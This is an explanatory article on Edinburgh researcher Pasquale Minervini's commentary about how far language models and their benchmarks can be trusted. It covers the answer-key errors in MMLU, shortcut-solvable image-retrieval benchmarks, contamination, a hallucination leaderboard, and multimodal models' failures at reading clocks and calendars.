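# Pasquale Minervini's public commentary on how far language models and their benchmarks can be trusted

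## Who is Pasquale Minervini, and where does he comment on language models?

Pasquale Minervini is a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Miniml.AI, which builds AI systems for clients. He comments publicly on language models, which generate text by predicting one piece after another and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. He discusses errors in the tests that rank these models, false or unsupported statements in their output, and simple tasks, such as reading a clock, that otherwise capable models get wrong.

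Minervini mostly posts about new papers, some by other researchers and some that he wrote, usually with several students and colleagues. The evidence for his own views is therefore a few short remarks and a much larger body of joint research.

### Career and interests

Minervini earned his doctorate in machine learning at the University of Bari in Italy. According to Underline's *Pasquale Minervini*, a biography on a site that hosts conference talks, he then held postdoctoral posts at Bari (2015) and at the INSIGHT Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland (2016), and worked at University College London from 2017 to 2022, eventually as a senior research fellow. He moved to Edinburgh in September 2022. The University of Edinburgh's *Dr Pasquale Minervini* (2024), an official staff page, lists him as a Lecturer in Natural Language Processing in the School of Informatics. Another of the university's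 staff pages, *Pasquale Minervini*, adds that he directs four undergraduate degree programmes in AI there. He is also a Scholar of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

His early research was on relational learning, in which a system learns from links between things (this drug treats that disease), and on neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. In 2020 his team won two of the three tracks of a competition in open-domain question answering, where a system answers factual questions without being given the passage that contains the answer. He also worked on MedDistant19, an attempt at a more accurate test for software that extracts medical relationships from text. These last two projects relate more directly to his later commentary, because they show that he was concerned with what models know, and whether the tests of that knowledge are sound, before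 ChatGPT made either question popular.

Miniml gives him a commercial interest in the subject. Compare the Cloud's *Miniml*, a directory entry that the company has not claimed, describes an Edinburgh consulting and development business in machine learning, NLP and generative AI. Such a business gains when clients believe that language models are useful, but also when they believe that the models are unreliable enough to need expert handling, so the interest does not bias his remarks in one obvious direction. Industry also pays for some of his university work. In June 2024, Minervini advertised a three-year research post in *Homepage of Dr Pasquale Minervini*, on a Huawei-funded project for which he is principal investigator.

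### The terms he uses

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark's answer key, or "ground truth", lists the answers that count as correct. Keys contain mistakes, which matter more as models improve. If the key to a 100-question test is wrong on five questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, and a weaker model that shares some of the key's mistakes can score higher. Minervini co-wrote a study that looked for such errors in MMLU.

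Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. If a developer trains a model on a website that contains last year's exam and its solutions, the model may reproduce the solutions instead of working them out, which raises its score without improving its ability. Contamination can also lead a model to match errors in the answer key. In the example above, a score of 98 should arouse suspicion because the model may have seen the wrong answers during training.

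Researchers use the word "hallucination" in more than one sense. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI researcher Kalai uses it for statements that are plausible but factually incorrect, such as the wrong date of birth for a real scientist. In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Brunello (2026) notes that the literature has no single definition, and also counts output that is logically inconsistent or unfaithful to the input, such as a sentence that nothing in the supplied text supports.

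*Understanding Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature review by the research group WS-DL, cites a survey by Huang and colleagues that divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the output contradicts facts about the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the text or instructions that the user supplied.

Faithfulness to a source is different from factuality. For example, a user might ask a model to summarise a news article that gives a firm's profit as £2 million. A summary that gives the profit as £3 million is unfaithful. A summary with the right profit is also unfaithful if the model adds the year the firm was founded from its training data, even if the year is correct, because the article doesn't include it. If the article itself got the profit wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error. The claim that a model "hallucinates less"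 therefore means little unless the reader knows which property was measured. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes cares mostly about faithfulness, while a student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution without attaching a document needs factuality, because there is no source text to be faithful to.

A multimodal model takes images as well as text, so a user can show it a photograph of a wall clock and ask the time.

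### Where he comments

On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, Minervini posts under the name neuralnoise.com, which is also his website's address. The account is active but contains little commentary. Of its 24 entries between early June and 17 October 2025, 15 were reposts of other people's posts. Of the nine he wrote himself, three drew attention to papers or conference presentations, two were greetings or congratulations, and two were jokes. In the other two, he shared a software tool and urged conference reviewers to reply to authors. Only one of the nine, about a paper on reasoning models, makes a serious general statement about how language models behave.

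His account on X, @PMinervini, is harder to consult because X shows logged-out readers little of a user's timeline.

Minervini uses his blog at neuralnoise.com mostly for announcements rather than longer arguments. Of the ten posts on its front page, five invite applications from postdoctoral researchers or doctoral students, four describe his group's recent research, and one is a technical note on spreading information through a network. One of the research posts opens with the opinion that academic work risks losing touch with practical use, then describes his own group's contributions, including evaluation methods and help with several industry products.

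Journalists and press officers have brought his group's work to a much larger audience. On 13 March 2025 the University of Edinburgh announced a study which found that most AI models struggle with clocks and calendars. Minervini co-wrote the study, but the quotations in the coverage may not be his. For example, DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, quoted his co-author Rohit Saxena, who said that the findings point to "a significant gap" in the ability of AI to do what most people learn early in life.

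Minervini responded cheerfully to the publicity. He said he was "madly in love" with an article about the study in *The Sun*, a British tabloid, and later told his followers that he had talked to *The Verge*, an American technology publication, about the same research "and much more". The interview matters more than his announcement of it because it includes his own remarks at some length.

He also co-wrote an article for general readers about OpenAI's o1 models, *AI that mimics human problem solving big advance*. It first appeared in *The Conversation*, where academics write for the public, and the University of Edinburgh republished it on its own site. *Pasquale Minervini*, a directory profile of him as an author, dates the article to 25 November 2024 and lists no other article by him. Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, ran the piece a day later and describes three authors by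 their posts: two lecturers in NLP and a Chancellor's Fellow, all at Edinburgh.

Talks add little to his public commentary. Underline lists ten conference presentations connected with him, which cover specific papers on subjects ranging from compressing a model's memory to whether a language model can correct a physician. In February 2025 he announced an invited talk at an ELLIS workshop in Amsterdam, but the workshop was about structured data, such as graphs and tables, rather than the reliability of chatbots.

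The last source, Hugging Face's *Pasquale Minervini*, is his profile on a site where researchers share models and datasets. It contains no prose, but it lists him as a member of a group that runs a public leaderboard of hallucinations. He has commented on hallucinations and also helped to build the tools for measuring them.

### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

A comment by Minervini can be strong evidence of what he thinks without being strong evidence that he is right. In spring 2025, for instance, he wrote that Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, is "pretty good at updating personal websites". The remark clearly shows his opinion, but it describes his own experience with one tool on one chore and is not a measurement.

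A joint paper sets out its data and methods, so other researchers can check the result, but its wording belongs to a group. Only one of the ten presentations that Underline lists has Minervini as first author. In NLP the first author has usually done most of the work, while senior academics supervise and advise. It is fair to hold him to the main findings of a paper he signed, but less fair to treat a phrase from its final section as his personal view. The same caution applies to the article in *The Conversation*, since a reader cannot tell which of the three authors wrote which sentence.

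Minervini writes paper announcements more often than anything else, and it is easy to read too much into them. On 17 October 2025 he recommended "Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback", work that Yu Zhao had done during an internship at Microsoft Research. (GUI grounding means finding the button or field on a screen that an instruction refers to.) He reported record results on two benchmarks, with gains of 5.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 110.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The larger figure must be a relative gain, since a score out of 100 cannot rise by more than 100 points. The new score is therefore a little over twice the old one, but without the old score a reader cannot tell whether the model is now good at the task.

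Minervini added no caveat about either benchmark. Even given his interest in faulty tests, I doubt this shows that he thinks these two are sound. People who announce a colleague's paper give the headline numbers whatever they think of benchmarks in general, so the post is good evidence that he wanted people to read the paper, but of little else.

 

A repost is even weaker evidence of his views, because someone else wrote it. One repost in his feed reads "We are thrilled to announce the Common Pile", a large collection of openly licensed text for training language models. "We" means the team behind the collection, but a careless reader could easily credit Minervini with the project. A repost also does not reliably show that he agrees. He reposted a 24 July 2025 post in which another user, in a dispute about peer review, wrote "hard disagree here" and tagged his account. The repost alone does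 not show whether that user was disagreeing with him or supporting him. The dates can also mislead, because a repost carries the date of the original. A post from 12 June 2025 appears among his entries for 22 July.

Minervini also posts jokes. On 5 July 2025 he wrote "in 2025 we will have flying cars", in quotation marks and with three laughing faces. He was presumably mocking someone's overconfident forecast, but he didn't name the forecaster or the technology, so the post is poor evidence about AI progress.

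## What does he say is wrong with AI benchmarks?

Minervini makes his case against AI benchmarks mainly in two joint papers, one about MMLU and one about tests of image search. He is the last-named author of both, a position usually given to a senior academic. He has added very little in his own name. In a March 2025 blog post, he listed language model evaluation first among his group's recent work. The Bluesky posts he wrote himself between late February and October 2025 don't discuss the errors in MMLU. The closest is a note that his "amazing collaborators" would present papers at two conferences, one of them NAACL, where the MMLU study appeared that spring.

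### The errors in MMLU

Other people noticed the errors first. Philip L and Joshua Stapleton came across faulty MMLU questions while testing their own system, and in 2023 they showed them in a video on the YouTube channel AI Explained. Daniel Erenrich wrote a blog post about the same problem. But one commenter in an online discussion of the video replied that almost all datasets contain some wrong labels. The commenter said an error rate of roughly 10% is common in multiple-choice language tests written by crowdworkers, and that MMLU's was probably only 1 to 2%.

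A year later, in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) replaced the guess with a count. They drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 5,700 of its 14,042 questions, and 14 people checked them by hand. The annotators judged whether each question's wording and options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the correct one matched the key. They searched the web for the original question and compared its published answer with MMLU's, though they could overrule both. If they found no original, they looked for evidence in textbooks or on official websites, and if still unsure, they marked the question for an expert. The group published the annotated questions as MMLU-Redux.

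| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | An item on logical fallacies argues that Timothy is inedible because he is spoiled, then asks nothing |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | An astronomy item prints 10 to the power of 16 as 1016 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | A psychology item turns the correct figure, 0.12, into 0.42 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | A logic item accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same |
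| Wrong key | 1.42% | A virology item on preventing Ebola outbreaks has a key that differs from the textbook's |

The Ebola question has become the study's best-known example. As Gema and colleagues show, the options include rebuilding medical infrastructure, developing vaccines and sending in EU and US army teams. MMLU's answer key marks the army teams as correct. The question came from a virology textbook's accompanying quiz, which gives a different answer, so a person or program probably introduced the error while copying the question into MMLU. Copying caused many of the other faults too. The missing question about Timothy, for instance, was an instruction printed once at the top of a list of exercises.

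Together the five faults affect an estimated 6.49% of MMLU, or about 911 questions, but they are unevenly spread. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions had a fault, and 33 of those had the wrong answer marked as correct. College chemistry had 21 questions with that fault. In nine subjects, including prehistory and high school geography, the annotators found no faults.

The overall figure isn't precise to two decimal places. The annotators found faults in 338 of the 5,700 questions they sampled, or 5.9%. The estimate for the whole benchmark is higher because it gives large subjects more weight, and the largest by far is professional law, with 1,534 questions. The annotators faulted 18 of the 100 law questions they sampled, so law accounts for about 276 of the estimated 911 faulty questions. If the law sample had contained 14 faulty questions instead of 18, the estimate for all of MMLU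 would have been about 0.4 percentage points lower.

The commenter's estimate of 1 to 2% was right for the benchmark as a whole if "wrong labels" means wrong answer keys, for which the study's figure is 1.42%. Including questions with no correct option or several raises the total to 3.58%, and including unclearly worded questions raises it to 6.49%. The estimate was far too low for virology, where a third of the sampled keys were wrong. Anyone who quoted a model's virology score as evidence of its medical knowledge was badly misled.

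The larger number also warrants caution. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, and most of them work on language technology, so they had to rely on published sources in subjects such as law. Three annotators labeled five of the most error-prone subjects, and their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. On whether a question was faulty, kappa ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, and was 0.67 in virology. The annotators were also strict. They faulted a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born because the answer depends on when it is asked. That is a fair complaint about a test meant to last for decades, but few models would have got the question wrong because of it.

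### What the errors do to scores

If a share e of the answer keys is wrong and the questions are otherwise sound, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e. In the earlier example, five wrong keys out of 100 limit such a model to 95%.

A weaker model might answer a share a of the correctly keyed questions correctly and match the wrong key on a share m of the rest. Its score is then a(1 − e) + me. With e at 5%, a at 96% and m at 60%, it scores 94.2%, less than a point behind the perfect model, even though it gets one in 25 of the correctly keyed questions wrong. If m rises to 80%, it scores 95.2% and beats the perfect model. Near the ceiling, a gap of a point or less may reflect how often each model matches the key's mistakes. A gap of 20 points can't be explained that way, so a flawed test can still separate a good model from a poor one.

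A perfect model would score about 98.6% on MMLU if it lost only the questions with wrong answer keys, and 93.5% if it lost every faulty question. The real ceiling is presumably in between, since a model can match the key by luck when two options are correct.

Gema and colleagues tested the effect on ten leading models of the time in five of the worst subjects. In virology, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on all the questions, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the sound ones alone. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, rose from 16th place to first. In college chemistry, Qwen2 72B fell from first to eighth, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22nd to share first place.

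The rise in scores is convincing, but the changes in rank are weaker evidence than they look. The ranks before correction come from HELM, a public leaderboard with dozens of models, while the ranks after correction compare only the ten. Among those ten, Llama started eighth in virology. It now shares first place with three other models, and because only 43 sound virology questions remained, first and last place are just three questions apart. The correction shows that the original virology ranking was worthless, but not that the new one is right.

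In one of the study's more dramatic results, GPT-4's score in human sexuality reportedly fell from 0.91 on all questions to 0.43 on the sound ones. Removing the faulty questions can't explain that drop, because only 17 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty. Even if GPT-4 answered 91 correctly and all 17 faulty ones were among them, it still answered 74 of the remaining 83 correctly, which is 0.89. Perhaps the two scores come from different runs, or a scoring program failed to read some of the answers.

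MMLU-Redux is now used as a benchmark itself. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, lists developer-reported results for 47 models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max has the highest score, 95.0%, and the best open model has 94.9%, a difference of about six of the 5,700 questions. The dataset labels the faulty questions but keeps them, with their original answer keys, so a score also depends on how the developer handles them. If the developer leaves them in, they still limit how high a model can score.

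The annotators did not count repetition as a fault either. They noticed that about a fifth of the college physics questions were duplicates, but still passed all 100 as sound. The newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a later search that found 740 near-copies in MMLU, 212 of them exact, including 78 questions shared between clinical knowledge and college medicine. Repeated questions don't lower the highest score a model can reach, but they mean that the same piece of knowledge is counted twice.

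### Questions that a model can answer by a shortcut

A benchmark question can have a correct answer key and still fail to test what it was meant to test. Minervini discussed this problem in a November 2026 thread on CIRCUS, a study of image search, and on the use of psychophysics to evaluate models.

CIRCUS is about composed image retrieval, in which the user supplies a picture and a written change, and the system has to find a picture that fits both. For example, the user might supply a photograph of a dress and ask for something shiny and silver with shorter sleeves. Researchers treat a high score as evidence that a model can combine information from the picture and the text. But if the collection contains only a few shiny silver dresses, the text alone may be enough to find the right one. The model can then take a shortcut, ignoring the photograph and answering correctly without the ability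 that the question is meant to test.

*Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in four such benchmarks. The researchers ran every query through eleven models with both text and image, with the text and a plain black image, and with the image alone. A query counted as solved if a correct picture was among the model's top ten results. If any model solved it from one input alone, the researchers classed it as open to a shortcut.

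| Benchmark | Queries | Solvable from one input | Solved only with both | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 4,170 | 83.6% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| FashionIQ | 6,003 | 32.2% | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| LaSCo | 30,031 | 38.7% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| CIRCO | 220 | 74.5% | 24.1% | 1.4% |

Each query gets 22 chances to fail the test, which raises the share that fail. The best single model could solve 64.4% of CIRR's queries from one input, against 83.6% for all eleven models together. Even 64.4% is a poor result for a benchmark that is supposed to require both inputs, and luck doesn't explain it, since a random top ten from CIRR's 21,552 pictures would almost never contain the right one.

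The researchers then had people check 4,741 of the queries that no model could solve by a shortcut. Only 1,689, or 35.6%, were well formed. Most of the rejected queries were too broad, so many pictures in the collection fitted the request but the answer key accepted only one. MMLU has the same problem with questions that have several correct options. For CIRR, where people checked every remaining query, 303 of the original 4,170 remained after both stages.

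The surviving queries make up CIRCUS, and models do much worse on them. Qwen3-VL-8B found a correct picture for 70.1% of the original CIRR queries and 24.1% of the surviving ones. On CIRCO, which was already a cleaner benchmark, its score fell only from 86.4% to 71.4%.

The 24.1% figure is not a measure of the model's "real" ability. The selection removed every query that any model could solve the easy way, so the remainder was bound to be harder, as Attimonelli and colleagues acknowledge when they warn against reading the drop as a loss of capability. The audit also shows what a query requires, not how a model answered it, so a model that could have relied on the text alone may still have used the picture. The study does establish that a high score on CIRR is poor evidence that a model can combine text and picture.

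### Evaluation based on psychophysics

Psychophysics is the study of how the physical strength of a stimulus relates to what an observer perceives. One recent application to AI, though not necessarily the work in Minervini's thread, is *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026). It borrows a method from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who asked people to assign numbers to stimuli of different strengths. The new study puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the observer's place. The researchers vary one visual property across a controlled range, collect the model's numerical estimates, and fit the curve

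ψ = k·I^α

where I is the true strength of the stimulus, ψ is the model's estimate and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α is the interesting part. If α is 1, an estimate doubles whenever the stimulus doubles. If it is 0.7, a doubled stimulus raises the estimate by only about 62%, so the model increasingly understates large values relative to small ones.

An ordinary benchmark would reduce all this to the share of estimates that came close enough to the truth. Two models could have the same share even if one made random errors and the other underestimated every large value, and a user who wanted to correct for the error would need to know which. The researchers also set the stimuli themselves, so they know the true values and can produce new stimuli, which avoids many of MMLU's problems. But the method only suits properties that vary along a scale, so it can't measure knowledge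 of virology, for example.

### Contamination

Minervini's Bluesky posts from 2025 contain no comment of his own on contamination, but the MMLU paper mentions it. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models may have memorised these questions, since contamination can lead a model to match a wrong key.

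The inference is reasonable in general, but law and formal logic are poor examples of it. Eleven of the 18 faulty law questions and nine of the 13 faulty formal logic questions had several correct options. On such a question, a model can match the answer key by answering correctly, if it happens to choose the option the key lists. Virology or college chemistry would be a better test, because many of the answers in their keys are wrong.

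Unlike the other problems, contamination depends on the particular model as well as the benchmark. A wrong answer key affects every model tested, and any model able to use a shortcut can do so, but the same benchmark can be contaminated for one model and clean for another. Correcting MMLU's keys doesn't help when a model has memorised the questions, and because MMLU-Redux is public, developers can train on its corrections too, by accident or on purpose. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research therefore built a replacement, MMLU-CF, designed to prevent both accidental and deliberate contamination.

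### Can benchmarks be repaired?

Checking a benchmark by hand is slow, so in 2024 Minervini's group tested whether language models could do it instead. The best performer, Claude 3 Opus given Wikipedia passages to consult, caught about 83% of the faulty questions. But it raised so many false alarms that it scored only 41.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The group concluded that this was not good enough to produce a clean dataset.

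In 2025 researchers at the Stanford AI Lab tried a different approach, using the pattern of models' answers to flag suspect questions before anyone read them. Models that do well on the rest of a test should be more likely to get a sound question right. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. The researchers computed three statistics based on this idea for nine benchmarks and sent the most suspicious questions to human experts. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions.

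Their results support the MMLU study's main point with different data. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had found 88 invalid questions among 997. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from bottom before revision and second from top after it. The Stanford group also looked for correct answers that a scoring program rejects because of their format, such as "$4.00" where the key has "4", which the MMLU study had left out. When people checked 100 GSM8K questions, they found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of this fault. OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions in the same set with 98% precision. That is far better than the 2024 models did on MMLU, though a formatting fault is also much easier to spot than a wrong answer about virology.

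The statistical method has blind spots that matter for Minervini's other study. Truong explains in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the method assumes a benchmark measures a single ability, so a good question that draws on some other skill could look suspicious. More seriously, stronger models are probably better at using shortcuts too, so a question like those in CIRR could pass every statistical check. Detecting the shortcut requires removing the picture and testing whether models can still answer correctly.

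The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, makes a broader complaint than Minervini. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview by John Pavlus, presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. Neither of Minervini's two papers addresses whether the field should rank models by test scores at all, and both end with a cleaner test. Still, their findings fit quite well with Hardt's question of how flawed benchmarks could drive progress. A good many wrong labels would not erase a lead as wide as the one a neural network had over its rivals on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012, but they would erase the tenth of a point that separates two models at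 the top of MMLU-Redux.

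## How far does he think models can be trusted with facts and everyday tasks?

Minervini is not known to have said publicly how far people can trust language models in general. His view has to be inferred from a hallucination leaderboard he led, a small study of clocks and calendars, and some remarks to *The Verge* in November 2025. In the interview he explained that a chatbot can't tell the time because it has no clock. That is easy to fix. In the study, most models that were shown a clock misread it, which has proved harder to fix.

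### The Hallucinations Leaderboard

The leaderboard opened in early 2024 and ranked models by how well they avoided hallucinations. A launch post on Hugging Face credits Minervini with leading the project. The longer blog post that introduced it, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, is probably the closest thing to his own writing on the subject, since his account made nearly all the edits logged on Hugging Face. The post warns that a mistake such as changing an event's date from October 2023 to October 2006 in a summary matters most where precision is important, as in news, history and health.

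*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) used 15 tasks to score 20 openly available models on factuality and faithfulness. In the factuality tasks, the models answered trivia questions from memory and judged whether claims were true. In the faithfulness tasks, they summarised articles, answered questions about a passage and followed instructions.

Two of the faithfulness tasks test whether a model follows the text it is given when that text conflicts with what it has memorised. In NQ-Swap, the researchers replace the correct answer in a document with a random name of the same kind, and the model must answer with the replacement name. In MemoTrap, a model might have to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". A model that writes "fonder" has repeated the proverb instead of following the instruction. BLOOM 560M, a tiny model by the standards of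 the time, was one of the best on MemoTrap, presumably because it had memorised fewer proverbs.

The two scores often moved in opposite directions. When developers trained Mistral 7B to follow instructions, its faithfulness score rose from 38.6 to 43.3 and its factuality score fell from 55.4 to 50.7. Vicuna, a tuned version of Llama 2, gained 11.3 points on factuality and lost 0.8 on faithfulness. Of the seven tuned models that Hong and colleagues compare with their originals, three improved on both scores, one got worse on both, and three gained on one and lost on the other. This is weak evidence for the trade-off they suggest. It is safer to conclude that an improvement in one property is a poor predictor of change in the other.

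Larger models did better on both factuality and faithfulness, and usually gained more on factuality. The biggest GPT-Neo model, for instance, beat the smallest by 4.9 points on factuality and 2.2 on faithfulness. This fits the idea that larger models store more facts and rely on them more, even when the user has supplied a document.

Each score is an average of quite different measures, not a rate of hallucination, so a faithfulness score of 43 doesn't mean that 57% of the output was unfaithful. The summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary. An otherwise perfect summary that changed 2023 to 2006 would lose almost nothing.

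The blog post reports that one model came first in a test of self-consistency because it always returned an empty answer, and empty answers never contradict each other. Another did well at summarising news largely by copying the opening sentences.

The scores are now outdated. The models in the paper had at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and date from 2023 or earlier. The latest date on the project's page, Hugging Face's *hallucinations-leaderboard*, is June 2024, and in March 2026 the page showed only an error message in place of the leaderboard. Minervini is not known to have estimated how often current models hallucinate.

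### Clocks and calendars

The leaderboard tested only text. A year later, *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven multimodal models on pictures of clocks and calendars. The paper lists Minervini's company, Miniml.AI, as an affiliation.

The clock test had 62 pictures in six styles, including Roman numerals, black dials and clocks without a second hand. The models had to reply with only the time. The calendar test used pictures of ten full-year calendars, with six questions on each. Some questions asked which weekday a well-known date such as Christmas fell on, and others asked about the 100th or 153rd day of the year.

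| Model | Clocks read exactly (of 62) | Average clock error | Calendar answers correct (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 14 (22.6%) | 1 h 48 min | 19 (31.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 (8.1%) | 2 h 18 min | 26 (43.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 (6.5%) | 2 h 13 min | 28 (46.7%) |
| o1 | 3 (4.8%) | 2 h 13 min | 48 (80.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2 (3.2%) | 3 h 0 min | 7 (11.7%) |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 2 (3.2%) | 3 h 5 min | 12 (20.0%) |
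| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0 | 3 h 6 min | 11 (18.3%) |

The scoring was harsh. Gemini's answer of 10:39:15 for a clock that showed 10:40:15 counted as wrong. But strict scoring can't explain the average errors. On that measure, the three open models at the bottom of the table did no better than random guessing, which would be three hours out on average because the largest possible error on a 12-hour dial is six hours.

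The twelve clocks set exactly on the hour were the easiest and account for about 23 of the study's 30 exact readings, but all seven models misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00. On the other 50 clocks, the models together gave about seven exact readings in 350 attempts.

Many of the wrong answers were the same. Shown a clock at 12:53, four of the models replied 10:10 and a fifth replied 10:09. This probably comes from advertising, where watches almost always show 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, found the same pattern in image generators. He asked 52 of them for three clocks without naming a time, and in 67% of the images all three showed 10:10. If nearly all the clock photographs a model learns from show one time, that time is a good guess when the model can't make out the hands.

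The calendar result is harder to interpret. The answer is one of seven weekdays, so guessing would get about nine of the 60 right, and the three open models scored close to that. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before it answers, got 48 (80%), but that may reflect arithmetic more than reading the calendar. A model that can make out the year can calculate the weekday of any date without reading the grid, and it may remember which day Christmas fell on. Minervini's later study of image search looked for this kind of shortcut by blacking out the picture, but *Lost in Time* has no such check.

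Saxena and colleagues call the work preliminary and the dataset intentionally small. If the 62 clocks were a random sample of all clocks, Gemini's result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 14% to 34%. The order of GPT-4o, Claude and o1 on clocks isn't meaningful, since they are one picture apart. But 62 clocks are enough to show that a model can't tell the time if it answers 10:10 to almost all of them.

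### What the researchers and the press said

The University of Edinburgh's press release, *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars*, quotes all three authors, and Minervini's comments are the most restrained. He said that even advanced models can struggle with this seemingly simple task, and that the work reveals "critical gaps in visual reasoning". Rohit Saxena said that developers must address the shortfalls if AI is to succeed in scheduling, automation and assistive technology. Aryo Gema complained that research often emphasises complex reasoning while systems still fail at everyday tasks, and joked that AI's use in time-sensitive work might stay "stuck at the eleventh hour".

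Some coverage overstated the models' accuracy. In *Analog Soul*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai wrote that the models could read clocks only 25% of the time. That is the best model's score, rounded up; the average for all seven was about 7%. She also described the paper as awaiting peer review, but according to the university's release, it is a peer-reviewed workshop paper.

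### How well the clock result has held up

The best evidence on later models comes from ClockBench, a larger test that Alek Safar launched in September 2025. It has 180 specially made clocks and 720 questions, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of eleven models read 13.3%. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model must first decide whether the clock shows a possible time, and later has to add hours, turn the hands or change the time zone. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with those in *Lost in Time*.

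Models have quickly improved at reading analogue clocks. In April 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reported a top score of 50.6%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. By September, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, had reached 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for humans, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). The best models therefore no longer fail on most clocks, but they still misread about one in three, while people misread about one in eleven.

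Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because reading a clock face has a right answer and anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like. That is plausible, and if so, a better score might not reflect better visual ability in general.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, a November 2026 paper, contains indirect evidence that the weakness remains. It presents a system that draws clocks showing a requested time. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and ItsAboutTime, a much smaller network trained only to read clocks, checked the drawings. A drawing passed if the checker's reading put both hands within 6 degrees of their correct positions.

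| Checker | Drawings passed, quarter-hour times | Drawings passed, other times |
|---|---|---|
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

A misreading would rarely match the requested time by chance, so nearly all the drawings that ItsAboutTime passed were correct. GPT-5.6 therefore misread at least a third of the correct drawings when the time was something like 7:23. Like the models of early 2025, it did better when the hands were in familiar positions.

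The difficulty extends beyond clocks. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four consumer chatbots on the charts that opticians use, where the patient says which way a letter E is pointing. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. Each chatbot's answers were 96% to 100% consistent when repeated, so asking the weakest one again would usually produce the same answer, right or wrong. Asking a different chatbot was a better check, because agreement between models tracked accuracy closely.

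A broader test gives Gema's remark about everyday tasks some support, though the failures are now much rarer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same task. The researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one model failed in four tries, so these are awkward examples of easy tasks, and the error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

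Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. The earlier Edinburgh results were consistent with this. With reasoning, o1 reached 80% on calendars but read only three of 62 clocks correctly. On ClockBench's older leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, set to reason at length, scored only 11.1%. That looks like inverse scaling, where performance falls as reasoning increases, but the two versions may differ in other ways, and a high-reasoning model was at the top of the leaderboard by April 2026.

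### Missing information and misread information

Minervini's fullest remarks on how reliable models are at everyday tasks are in Elissa Welle's article *Why can't ChatGPT tell time?*, published by The Verge on 26 November 2025. Welle had asked ChatGPT for the current time and could not predict what answer she would get.

He explained that a model can tell the time if someone gives it a clock. Without one, he said, it is like something "just born in that moment". A language model learns from text that its developer collected months earlier, which can't include the time at which a user asks a question. Adding the current time to the model's input would fix this, but more training wouldn't.

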